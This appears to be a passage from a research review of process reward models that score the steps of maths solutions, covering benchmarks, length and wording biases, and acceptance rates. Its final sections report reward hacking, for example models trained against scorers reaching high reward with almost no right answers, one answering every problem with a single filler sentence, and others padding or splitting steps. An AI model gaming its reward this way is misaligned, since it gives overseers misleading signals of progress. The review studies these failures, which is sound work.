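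An ablation better isolates the effect of the labels. The team trained a second scorer on the same solutions, each cut off at its first mistake, and a third on solutions cut off the same way, with enough extra solutions to match the original number of step labels. The table shows the results with 64 candidates.

| Training labels | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.2% | 7 of 30 |
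| Up to the first mistake | 78.0% | 6 of 30 |
| Up to the first mistake, with extra solutions | 79.2% | 5 of 30 |

Labels after the first mistake added 1.2 points on MATH-500, or six problems, and extra solutions made up the difference. This gain is surprisingly small if scorers fail on long traces mainly because their training data lacks recoveries. It may be small because dropping the later steps does much less harm than marking them wrong, which teaches the scorer to penalize every step after an early mistake. The truncated scorers also trained on the generator's own long solutions, so they had already seen its writing style. However, the paper gives only best-of-N results for this comparison, and missing recoveries should do more harm to the scores of individual steps.

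### Scoring the working and the answer separately

A model like DeepSeek-R1 first writes a long reasoning trace and then a tidy, step-by-step final response. Both parts come from the same model and address the same problem, so they are useful for comparing styles. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter scorer to rate both parts of outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on 1,000 problems. They split the text into steps at blank lines and averaged the step scores.

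The two models' score distributions overlapped heavily on the traces, with DeepSeek-R1 somewhat higher on average, and were further apart on the final responses. Zou and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the scorer can't tell good traces from bad ones.

The comparison alone doesn't show that, because it doesn't label which traces were correct. Two models can write equally good traces, and a scorer can tell two models apart by recognising their prose. The team's new scorer does separate them clearly, but it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may do so because those traces are familiar.

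In their second experiment, the team had several scorers each rate 59,000 traces by Gemini. For each scorer, they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces that scorer rated highest. They then tested the fine-tuned models on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Source of the 1,000 training examples | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
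| Random choice | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork 7B | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, scoring only final responses | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human selection | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM 7B | 84.8 | 47.5 |

Zou and colleagues emphasise that none of the older scorers matched the human selection when rating the traces. But the large Qwen scorer's choices beat random ones by 8.6 points on MATH-500, so its ratings of long traces contained useful information. Scoring only the final responses raised the MATH-500 result by 0.8 points, or four problems, and the GPQA-Diamond result by three questions. These gains fit the idea that scorers do better on tidy text, but they are too small to be strong evidence for it.

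The test result also depends on how much a model can learn from the selected traces, not only on whether the scorer recognises correct reasoning. Keeping the traces with the highest average scores out of 59,000 will probably select many easy problems with clean solutions, and a model may learn little from those even if every score is accurate.

The ReasonFlux scorer differs from the others in what it learns to predict. Its target for each step in the trace combines three numbers. One measures how similar the step is to the corresponding step of the final response, another is GPT-4o's rating of its logic, and the third measures how well the step fits the one before it. Each number's weight grows with its size:

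$$r_t = \sum_k w_k\, r_t^{k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^j}}$$

The trace as a whole also has a target. GPT-4o summarises the strategy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tries the problem five times following that summary, and the target is the share of tries that succeed.

These targets reward more than correctness. If a step gets 0.9 for similarity to the final response, 0.5 for fit and only 0.1 for logic, the formula gives it 0.60, because higher scores get more weight. This may be one reason why the same scorer passed so many wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but other explanations are possible because that benchmark contains proofs rather than thinking traces.

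Older scorers can still help train a reasoning model. Zou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning, comparing three rewards. The model reached 89.6% on MATH-500 with a rule-based reward alone, 92.8% when they added ratings from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, and 94.8% when they added ratings from their own scorer instead.

### Finding mistakes in traces by QwQ and DeepSeek-R1

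*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests error detection more directly. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, about 16 per trace, and annotators with postgraduate degrees marked which sections contained errors. The researchers had first selected traces likely to contain errors, whereas the sets with and without detours both contained only right answers.

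Because cut-offs from short-solution benchmarks may not be reliable for long traces, the evaluation flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the scorer's average over the whole dataset. The F1 column shows how accurate these flags were. The last column, which needs no cut-off, shows how often the lowest-scoring section in a trace contained an error.

| Scorer | F1 | Lowest-scoring section wrong |
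|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 29.2 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 26.4 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek 8B | 12.0 | 12.6% |
| RLHFlow-Mistral 8B | 9.5 | 9.0% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 3.1 | 31.9% |
| Skywork 7B | 2.2 | 31.6% |

The section that the Skywork scorers rated lowest was wrong in nearly a third of traces, far more often than the section the RLHFlow scorers rated lowest. This is despite the Skywork scorers looking almost useless by F1.

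The cut-off rule may be responsible. Suppose a scorer gives every section either 0.1 or 0.9. If 20% of sections get 0.1, the average is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the cut-off, one standard deviation below the average, is 0.42 and the rule flags all the low-scoring sections. If 60% get 0.1, the average falls to 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so the cut-off is 0.03 and the rule flags nothing. The Skywork scorer rejected most correct steps in tests by Yang and colleagues. If it also gave low scores to most sections of DeltaBench, the rule would leave nearly all of those sections unflagged.

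Prompted language models also did poorly. GPT-4-turbo had the highest F1, at 40.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0, both slightly below the small Qwen scorer. These models are now old, but their results show that the task was hard even for models that could reason in writing before giving a verdict. DeltaBench has no matching set of short solutions, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length and how much from second thoughts.

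The kind of mistake mattered more than the subject for the small Qwen scorer. It scored 0.36 on calculation errors and 0.22 on errors of strategy, where a section may contain no false statement and still follow a bad plan. An unfamiliar subject doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The scorer was trained on mathematics, but its F1 was higher on science (31.1) and general reasoning (34.2) than on mathematics (29.6), though it was lower on programming (23.8).

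In the introduction to their DeltaBench paper, He and colleagues report that about 67.8% of reflections are useless, but in their chart 67.8% is the share of traces containing reflections in which none was effective. That share would presumably be lower in a reasoning model's ordinary output, because the team selected traces that probably had errors.

### Is an abandoned attempt correct?

Suppose the trace on the fraction problem had started by listing fractions equal to 2/5, such as 4/10 and 6/15, and had then switched to algebra. The list is correct, but the final answer doesn't depend on it. Whether the step deserves a high score depends on what the score is for.

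DeltaBench avoids the choice by having annotators label correctness and usefulness separately. They judged about 27% of the reasoning not useful. The list would probably get a high Monte Carlo label, since a completer could easily solve the problem from there. It would probably score low on the similarity part of the ReasonFlux target, since nothing in the final response resembles it.

Scoring a model's second thoughts raises the same difficulty. *OPERA* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, counts a second thought as productive if it contains a word from a fixed list and makes the reference answer more likely, so a useful correction that uses none of those words gets no credit. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) instead has a grader check whether the doubted step was actually wrong, which separates real corrections from needless ones.

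Different definitions of a correct step could produce both of the failures that Yang and colleagues found on individual steps. Under their rules, the trace about the runners has seven correct steps and four wrong ones. A scorer that perfectly followed the rule "everything after the first mistake is wrong" would accept only steps 1 to 4, giving a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/7, or 0.57. A scorer that perfectly judged each step by its own logic would reject only steps 5 and 8, where the model turns the fraction upside down, and accept the two rankings that follow from it. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 7/9, or 0.78. The Skywork and Math-Shepherd scorers resemble the first case, and the Qwen scorer resembles the second.

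Differing definitions of a correct step could fully explain these scores only if the test set were extreme. Nearly two thirds of the correct steps would have to come after a mistake to account for Skywork's recall of 0.351. If 60% of steps are correct, about 84% of the wrong ones would have to be sound deductions from earlier mistakes to account for the Qwen scorer's precision. The paper doesn't report either share.

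Results from *Hard2Verify* also suggest that definitions are partly responsible. The scorer listed there as UniversalPRM comes from *AURORA*, in which Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) objected to first-error labelling and had a language model label every step of a solution. UniversalPRM caught many more wrong steps than the Qwen scorer of the same size but located the first error no more often, so its advantage seems to come from later steps, where the definitions differ. Some of the advantage could also come from a stricter cut-off, since UniversalPRM passed fewer of the correct steps.

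The definitions agree about the first mistake itself, and scorers often miss that as well. In DeltaBench, the small Qwen scorer gave the first wrong section the lowest score in 35% of traces. (This is a strict measure, since a later section may deserve an even lower score.)

Newer work has done little to separate the two explanations. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, still concentrates on finding the first wrong step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) looks for defects throughout long traces. It reports that a single prompted judge is adequate for short outputs but fails on long ones, and it combines several judges instead of training a step scorer. *ReasoningLens* (2026) introduces a benchmark of long traces with errors at known positions. GPT-5.4 discarded traces that already contained mistakes, then inserted new mistakes into the rest. This makes the errors easier to control,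 but the filter also tends to remove traces in which a model made and then corrected its own mistake.

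## Which surface features do the scores follow?

Comparing generating models rarely shows which feature of the text a scorer responded to, because many features change together. Researchers have isolated two features, step length and wording, by editing solutions without changing the reasoning. Evidence for other possible cues comes from removing information or from comparing the solutions a scorer prefers with the rest.

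### Longer steps

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened solution steps either by writing each step twice or by having a DeepSeek model rewrite it at greater length with the same meaning. In one duplicated example, which converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the sentence that works out r = √(0² + 3²) = 3 appears twice. They report that a scorer consistently gave the lengthened steps higher scores than the originals.

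The rise appears only in a plot of scores against lengths, without an average, so its size is unclear. The plot also uses the DeepSeek rewrites. Duplicating a step can't change its mathematics, but rewriting it might clarify it or fill a small gap, and a scorer would be right to reward that.

Their correction has three parts. The simplest is a penalty proportional to the number of tokens in the step, ℓ, so the score r becomes

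$$r^* = r - \alpha\,\ell$$

The next part is a bias estimator, a separate module that predicts how much of a score is due to length so that this amount can be subtracted. Zheng and colleagues train it to make the corrected score uncorrelated with length. They compute the correlation separately for correct and wrong steps, because the two groups may differ in length for good reasons. An added cross-entropy term keeps the corrected score useful for telling correct steps from wrong ones.

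The last part trains the scorer and the estimator together. The training penalises the scorer's output for correlating with length and rewards the estimator's output, b, for doing so. The final score is

$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b)$$

where σ again squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and the constant c sets the strength of the correction.

To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues gave scorers eight original solutions and eight lengthened ones for each problem. They ranked these candidates by their lowest step score. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for solutions by Llama-3-70B and a scorer the team trained on PRM800K.

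| Parts in use | Correct choices | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 |
| Penalty | 44.8% | 495 |
| Estimator | 44.8% | 525 |
| Penalty and estimator | 48.0% | 370 |
| Joint training and estimator | 48.2% | 495 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313 |

The version with only the penalty and the version with joint training but no penalty chose solutions of the same average length, but their accuracy differs by 3.4 points. Joint training must therefore help by some means other than favouring short solutions, perhaps because it trains the scorer again. Choosing shorter solutions also doesn't show that a scorer is more accurate in this test, because a lengthened solution has the same answer as its original and preferring the longer copy doesn't reduce accuracy. The bias towards length reduces accuracy only when a long wrong solution outscores a short correct one.

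The full correction added an average of 3.6 points across MATH-500 and GSM-Plus (a set of altered grade-school problems) for solutions by Llama-3-70B, and 1.1 points for solutions by each of two smaller models. Correcting the released Math-Shepherd scorer without retraining it added half a point or less.

The best correction strength was c = 1.1 for solutions written by Llama-3-70B and c = 0.7 for those written by a Mistral model, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to differences in the models' verbosity and style. If r lies between 0 and 1, as they define it, then a larger b lowers every score when c = 1.1, but when c = 0.7 it raises the score of any step that the scorer rates above 0.7. The setting that worked best for Mistral may therefore still reward length in highly rated steps.

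### Other words for the same step

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the scores changed. Their dataset, PRM-BiasBench, includes four kinds of edit that should not change the score and four that mostly should. They tested two 7-billion-parameter scorers. For Qwen they used the lowest step score, because that scorer was trained to find the first error. For Skywork they used the last step's score, because that scorer estimates the chance that the solution will succeed.

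| Edit | Qwen, average change | Skywork, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder clauses within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in another problem's question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

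The wording edits are modest. One changes "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together" and leaves the arithmetic after it unchanged. Edits of this kind didn't change either scorer's scores much, and the spread was also small, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08.

The quality control may make the scorers look more robust than they are. GPT-4o checked that each edit preserved the meaning, and people then reviewed only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. Faulty edits that GPT-4o missed could therefore be caught only if they had moved the score by that much.

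Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step scorers detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. Their table doesn't support that for the Qwen scorer, whose scores fell by an average of 0.78 for a false assumption and 0.01 for a rephrasing. The scorer still missed some false assumptions completely. The changes in score were mostly near −1 or near zero, and if every score had either dropped by 1 or stayed the same, an average drop of 0.78 would mean that about a fifth stayed the same.

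Skywork's drop of 0.15 looks much worse, but how bad it is depends on the edit. In the printed example, the edit adds a sentence to a solution about remainders. The sentence assumes that two numbers, a and b, are larger than 20, which nothing in the problem justifies. If the rest of the solution never uses this assumption, the answer is still right, and a scorer that predicts whether the answer will be right should hardly change its score. The minimum step score would reflect an unjustified sentence anywhere in the solution, while the last step's score may not. Part of the difference between the two scorers could therefore come from how the step scores are aggregated.

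The main text and the table give inconsistent results for solutions paired with another problem's question. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with most changes near −0.8, while Qwen largely keeps its high scores. In the table, Qwen's scores fall more on average (−0.32) than Skywork's (−0.20). Qwen's average is compatible with the text if many scores stayed the same and some fell sharply. Skywork's average is not, because with the reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more.

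The table may contain a copying error, since Skywork's average and standard deviation are identical for the swapped question and the removed question. Independent tests of Skywork also support the text over the table.

### Solutions without their question

Those tests are in Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed parts of what the scorer reads and checked how well it could still choose among solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of maths problems. Skywork chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and RLHFlow-DeepSeek among eight by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. (The averages are recalculated from the four results, since one printed average is a point too low.)

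| What the scorer reads | Skywork 7B | RLHFlow-DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer, single attempt | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 65.5 | 29.7 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.5 | 23.2 |

Skywork chose almost as well without the question, but with another problem's question it did no better than a single attempt. RLHFlow-DeepSeek lost about a quarter of its gain without the question, which is more than the "minimal impact" described in the paper's summary. With another problem's question, it did worse than a single attempt.

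The scorers evidently compare the solution with the question when they have one. When Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, Skywork's scores changed more than when they removed the question, especially on GSM8K. If a scorer ignored the question, changing it would do no more harm than removing it. So their conclusion that scorers reward solutions for being consistent and don't check whether they answer the problem can't be a full explanation.

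Removing the question also removes less information than it seems to, because solutions usually restate the problem. The first three lines of the algebra example give the numerator as x, the denominator as 3x − 7, and the value of the fraction as 2/5, so a careful reader could find the slip in line 6 without seeing the question. The reader would need the question to catch a misreading, such as if line 2 had given the denominator as 3x + 7 and everything after it had followed correctly.

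The scorers may judge a solution mostly by whether its lines agree with each other. This would be enough for many problems, but it would miss mistakes that leave the text consistent, which seem to be more common in stronger models' solutions. It might also work less well for a model that starts calculating without restating the problem, though Xu and colleagues didn't compare solutions with and without a restatement.

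The drop of 0.20 that Tiwari and colleagues measured when they removed the question is consistent with Skywork's nearly unchanged choices. If all the solutions to a problem lose about the same amount, the highest-scoring one still ranks first.

### Two answers on length

Zheng and colleagues found that scorers favour longer steps. But Tiwari and colleagues found that making steps wordier hardly changed the scores and, if anything, lowered them. They suggest that these scorers have largely overcome the length bias seen in outcome reward models.

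Zheng and colleagues used Math-Shepherd and a scorer they trained on PRM800K, while Tiwari and colleagues tested Qwen and Skywork, which are newer and generally stronger. If newer scorers are less sensitive to length, both results could be right.

The amount of added text is a less convincing explanation. The one wordier step that Tiwari and colleagues print is more than twice as long as the original, so their edits don't seem to add much less text than writing a step twice. But the edits add connecting phrases and never repeat a calculation, and a scorer might respond to repeated equations but not to phrases such as "in order to solve for the variable x".

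Aggregation may hide some of the effect of length. Zheng and colleagues plot the scores of single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues report one score per solution. If length raised the scores of only those steps that were already rated well, the lowest score in the solution would not change. But a bias that raised every step's score would also raise the minimum and the last score, so aggregation can't hide it.

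The Qwen scorer's scores may also have had little room to rise. Changing the numbers in the question lowered them by 0.85 on average. Since scores range from 0 to 1, the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the wordier versions came from the same solutions, their scores could have risen by at most 0.15 on average, and many of the originals probably scored so close to 1 that they could only fall. This would also explain why wordier and terser versions both lost a little, whereas a length bias should push them in opposite directions. Skywork's originals could have scored lower, since changing the numbers lowered its scores by only 0.45. The fact that its scores barely changed for wordier versions is therefore better evidence against a length bias.

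Nobody seems to have tested Qwen and Skywork on the duplicated steps, or Math-Shepherd on the PRM-BiasBench edits. For now, the evidence for the bias is strongest for the older scorers. The bias would also fit Snell and colleagues' finding that search with their PaLM 2 scorer produced solutions padded with repetitive steps.

A length bias could favour a model that puts more text into each step. Splitting the same text into more steps tends to lower the solution's overall score if the user takes the product or the minimum of the step scores.

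### Resemblance to familiar reasoning

A scorer might prefer solutions with reasoning like that in its training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, tested whether scorers transfer between subjects, then looked for this preference. For the transfer test, they trained two 72-billion-parameter scorers from the same Qwen2.5 model, one on maths and the other on programming, and had both choose among candidate programs. The table shows the share of correct choices, averaged over four programming benchmarks. Each problem had eight candidates for the first two generating models and four for the last.

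| Generating model | Majority vote | Maths-trained scorer | Code-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The maths-trained scorer did slightly better than the code-trained one for every generating model. A new subject evidently doesn't ruin a scorer, at least when the solutions come from the Qwen family, as they all did here. The comparison doesn't show that training on code is useless, because a language model labelled the code data, while people labelled PRM800K, which was part of the maths data.

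To explain the transfer, Chen and colleagues measured how similarly a language model processes two pieces of text. For each parameter θᵢ of a reference model F and each text s, they computed

$$A_i = \left|\,\theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Each parameter is given a number that is large if the parameter matters for the model's output on a given text. The researchers then compared the lists of these numbers for solutions to maths and to programming problems, using a normalised product like a cosine. The similarity was 26.75 for solutions that no scorer had selected, 29.07 if the scorer had chosen the maths solutions, 29.42 if it had chosen the programs, and 30.95 if it had chosen both. They infer that the scorer prefers responses with similar underlying patterns.

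We would also expect these numbers from a scorer that simply chooses correct solutions. Solutions can go wrong in many ways, so correct ones may be more alike than incorrect ones, even across subjects. Choosing both sets gives an increase of 4.20, slightly less than the sum of the increases from choosing each alone (4.99), so there is no sign of a special match between the two choices. A better test would compare chosen and unchosen solutions that are equally correct.

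The measure also compares chosen maths solutions with chosen programs, not with the scorer's training data, so it can't show that either resembles that data. The other evidence is one correct solution in which steps that rethink earlier work got higher scores. If that pattern is general, it contrasts with Yang and colleagues' finding that Skywork and Math-Shepherd rejected many correct solutions with a detour.

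### The habit of accepting

Some scorers accept most steps regardless of their content. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this using correct PRM800K solutions that GPT-4o had rewritten to contain errors. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. People checked a tenth of the problems and found the changes sound in over 92% of those. The table adds the Qwen scorer's results on the same benchmark from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026).

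| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek 8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval 7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval 34B | 79.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 30.1% | 79.7% |

Skywork doesn't show this tendency. It rejects most correct steps, as it did on the long solutions Yang and colleagues used. Its overall score is unclear, because Song and colleagues give 65.1 in their main results and 36.2 next to these accuracies. A different cut-off could produce this gap.

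Some of the missed errors are redundant or circular steps, which PRMBench counts as wrong even if everything in them is true. A scorer that learned to judge correctness would accept them. They make up about 27% of the wrong steps, based on the numbers of problems and errors in each category. But even if the Qwen scorer accepted all of them, it must also have accepted more than half of the other wrong steps.

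Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct. A scorer with accurate probabilities for that mix should give a step 0.73 if nothing in the text points either way. More generally, its odds that a step is correct are

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{0.731}{0.269}\times\frac{\text{how common such a step is among correct steps}}{\text{how common such a step is among wrong steps}}$$

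The first fraction is about 2.7, so a step's score falls below 0.5 only if the step looks more than 2.7 times as typical of wrong steps as of correct ones. A scorer can therefore give high scores without following any feature of the text.

This account has two problems. The Qwen scorer learned from solutions by Qwen models, so the mix in PRM800K can't explain its generous scores, though the scorer's own training data may have had a similar mix. Also, a shift of this kind moves every score in the same direction, so a stricter cut-off would correct it, and the shift wouldn't affect which of two steps gets the higher score.

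Agrawal and colleagues tested a remedy called PRISM, which trains on pairs of steps instead of single ones. Each pair continues the same partial solution, once correctly and once incorrectly, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Only the difference between the two scores in each pair counts. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Treating later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations raised the number to about 220,000. In the algebra example, "So x = 6" would be wrong straight after line 2, and so would the correct "So x = 14", because nothing yet justifies it. Pairs in which the scorer preferred the wrong step were dropped, and training used the rest in order of difficulty.

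| Version of the Qwen scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| Further training on the enlarged data, ordinary loss | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% |

The middle row gives the best evidence about the cause. The enlarged data contain equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, yet further training on them with the ordinary loss barely changed the scorer. Label imbalance therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the further training was too brief to undo what the scorer had already learned.

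PRISM's improvement is also concentrated in redundant and circular steps, where the score rose from 52.1 to 59.7. The score for false statements, contradictions and misapplied theorems stayed at 71.0. This may be because the added pairs teach the scorer to reject true statements that appear in the wrong place.

On ProcessBench, where people marked naturally occurring mistakes, the stricter scorer gained little or nothing. On its OlympiadBench problems, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but accuracy on sound ones fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, so F1 dropped from 66.7 to 64.8. On GSM8K, F1 rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.4.

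Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances matter more than false alarms when someone uses a scorer to choose among solutions. They consider a scorer that only accepts or rejects, with a random choice among the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, f the chance of accepting a wrong one and g the chance of rejecting a right one. With enough samples, the chosen solution is right with probability

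$$\frac{p\,(1-g)}{p\,(1-g) + (1-p)\,f}$$

If half the solutions are right, and a scorer accepts 30% of the wrong ones (f) and rejects none of the right ones (g), the limit is 77%, and more sampling does not raise it. If the scorer also rejected half of the right solutions, the limit would be 63%. These false alarms lower the limit for every scorer above, because each makes both kinds of error. If f were zero, false alarms would only increase the number of samples needed. Real scorers also give graded scores, which allow a choice among the accepted solutions.

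A step's position may also affect its score. In PRMBench, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval caught more inserted errors when they came later in the solution, whereas prompted commercial models did about equally well everywhere. Late steps might get lower scores because they are late, or an error might be easier to spot when more text comes before it. If lateness lowered the scores, the scorers would also reject more correct steps near the end, but Song and colleagues plot only the wrong steps.

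### Does any cue explain the loss on a new model?

Editing experiments show that some scorers give longer steps higher scores, that wording has little effect on Qwen's and Skywork's scores, and that a mismatch with the question has a large effect on scores. The evidence on resemblance and position is correlational. The scorers' tendency to accept steps is well measured, but its cause is uncertain.

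None of these studies shows that a particular cue causes the loss on a new generating model. To establish this, a study would have to test a scorer on both its training generator and another model, measure how the two models differ in the cue, and show that removing the cue's influence closes some of the gap in the scorer's performance. Zheng and colleagues come fairly close for length, because they tested their correction on three generating models. But their own scorer learned from PRM800K solutions, which GPT-4 wrote, so all three models were new to it. Without results for the training generator, their gains can't be compared with the loss on a new model.

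Agrawal and colleagues had the Qwen scorer choose among solutions to 100 MATH-500 problems from a Qwen maths model and from a model outside its family, Llama-3.2-3B. PRISM helped more with Llama's solutions, which is consistent with false acceptances being a larger problem outside the scorer's own family. However, the retraining changed more than the scorer's readiness to accept, and there is more room for improvement when the generating model is right less often.

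Rephrasing changed scores only slightly in PRM-BiasBench, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain a large loss by the Qwen or Skywork scorers. It can still affect a close choice. If two solutions score 0.95 and 0.93, a rephrasing that lowers the first by 0.03 reverses their order. GPT-4o made all the edits within existing steps, in ProcessBench's standardised layout, so the rewritten solutions differ less from the originals than another model's solutions would. The same team found a much larger effect when they rephrased solutions by a model that had learned to maximise Skywork's scores.

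## Which features does a model adopt when the scorer rewards it?

The rewording tests used solutions that nobody had selected for high scores. But reinforcement learning with the scorer's output as the reward shifts the generating model's writing towards whatever scores well, so the model's solutions show which features earn reward without making the answer right.

Even a rare flaw can take over. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Agrawal and colleagues point to the standard solution of this problem:

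$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model writes step y, π*(y) is the probability that the ideal trained model writes it, r(y) is the step's score, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, a wrong step scores 0.9, and a correct one scores 0.6. Training then multiplies the odds of the wrong step over the correct one by e³, or about 20. If the original model wrote the wrong step a tenth as often as the correct one, the trained model writes it about twice as often. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop before reaching it.

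### High reward and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME24 problems, with all reward coming from a scorer. The training method, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30.

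The problems were very hard for such a small model, which limits what the run can show. If 2% of a model's attempts are right, a group of eight contains no right answer 85% of the time. In those groups, the scorer only ranks wrong solutions against each other. Even a reward for correct final answers would teach the model little at that success rate.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on MATH, an easier set of problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 39.8% on MATH-500 after training on final answers, but only 14.2% after training on the product of the Qwen scorer's step scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were almost equal, at 61.7% and 61.0%. The larger model may be less prone to exploiting the scorer. But the team trained only a small set of parameters added to that model, which may also have limited how much its writing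 could change.

### How much of the gain was wording?

Tiwari and colleagues then gave the Skywork-trained model new problems, from AIME25, and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions had an average score of 0.246. The trained model's averaged 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

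They attribute this 43% to style and call the other 57% the content component, but the accuracy figures make it unlikely that the 57% came from better mathematics. Skywork's score estimates the chance of success, so an average of 0.472 should mean that nearly half of the rephrased solutions were right. But the model solved almost none of the problems it had trained on, and it probably didn't do much better on new ones.

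Rephrasing leaves many features unchanged, including the number and order of the steps, the choice of method and the claim to have found an answer. A model can learn any of these without reasoning better. Some of its solutions may also have got further before the first mistake, which would be a real improvement that checking only final answers would miss. The 43% is therefore the part of the gain that depended on wording, and features unrelated to correctness probably account for much more.

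The experiment also lacks a control. The team doesn't report how rephrasing affects the original model's solutions, so some of the 0.169 drop could come from the rephrasing itself.

In the tests on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02. One possible reason for the difference is that those tests used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter scorer, while the training run used the smaller one. But a single scorer could produce both results, because training selects wording that scores well. An ordinary solution's wording hasn't been selected this way, so a new wording scores about the same on average. The changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.05. If they follow a bell curve around −0.02, the best of 1,000 rewordings of a solution would raise its score by about 0.14. Training similarly searches for high-scoring wording, and once it has found some, most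 rephrasings will lower the score.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The team used the lowest step score as the reward, and a solution without any mathematics has no wrong step. The scorer arguably judged the sentence correctly, and the fault was in the reward, which penalized mistakes but did not require a solution to contain an answer.

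### Shorter, longer or padded

A scorer can also favour odd solutions when the generating model doesn't change. In the 2024 experiments with PaLM 2, the scorer had learned from PaLM 2's own solutions, but search guided by it sometimes produced solutions that had only one or two steps or ended in repetition. One of the repetitive solutions solved a unit-conversion puzzle correctly, and the line stating the answer scored 0.92. It then went on with lines such as "And we're done!", most of which scored about 0.90. These extra lines barely lowered the solution's score, so the search didn't remove them.

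In *ScalePRM*, the same scorer led to opposite habits under different reward formulas. The scorers were 14-billion-parameter models that write out their verdicts, and the model in training was Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict, with no rules about format | Appended unrelated problems that it could solve |
| 60% overall verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Split simple operations into many steps |
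| Overall verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | Wrote more and more steps |
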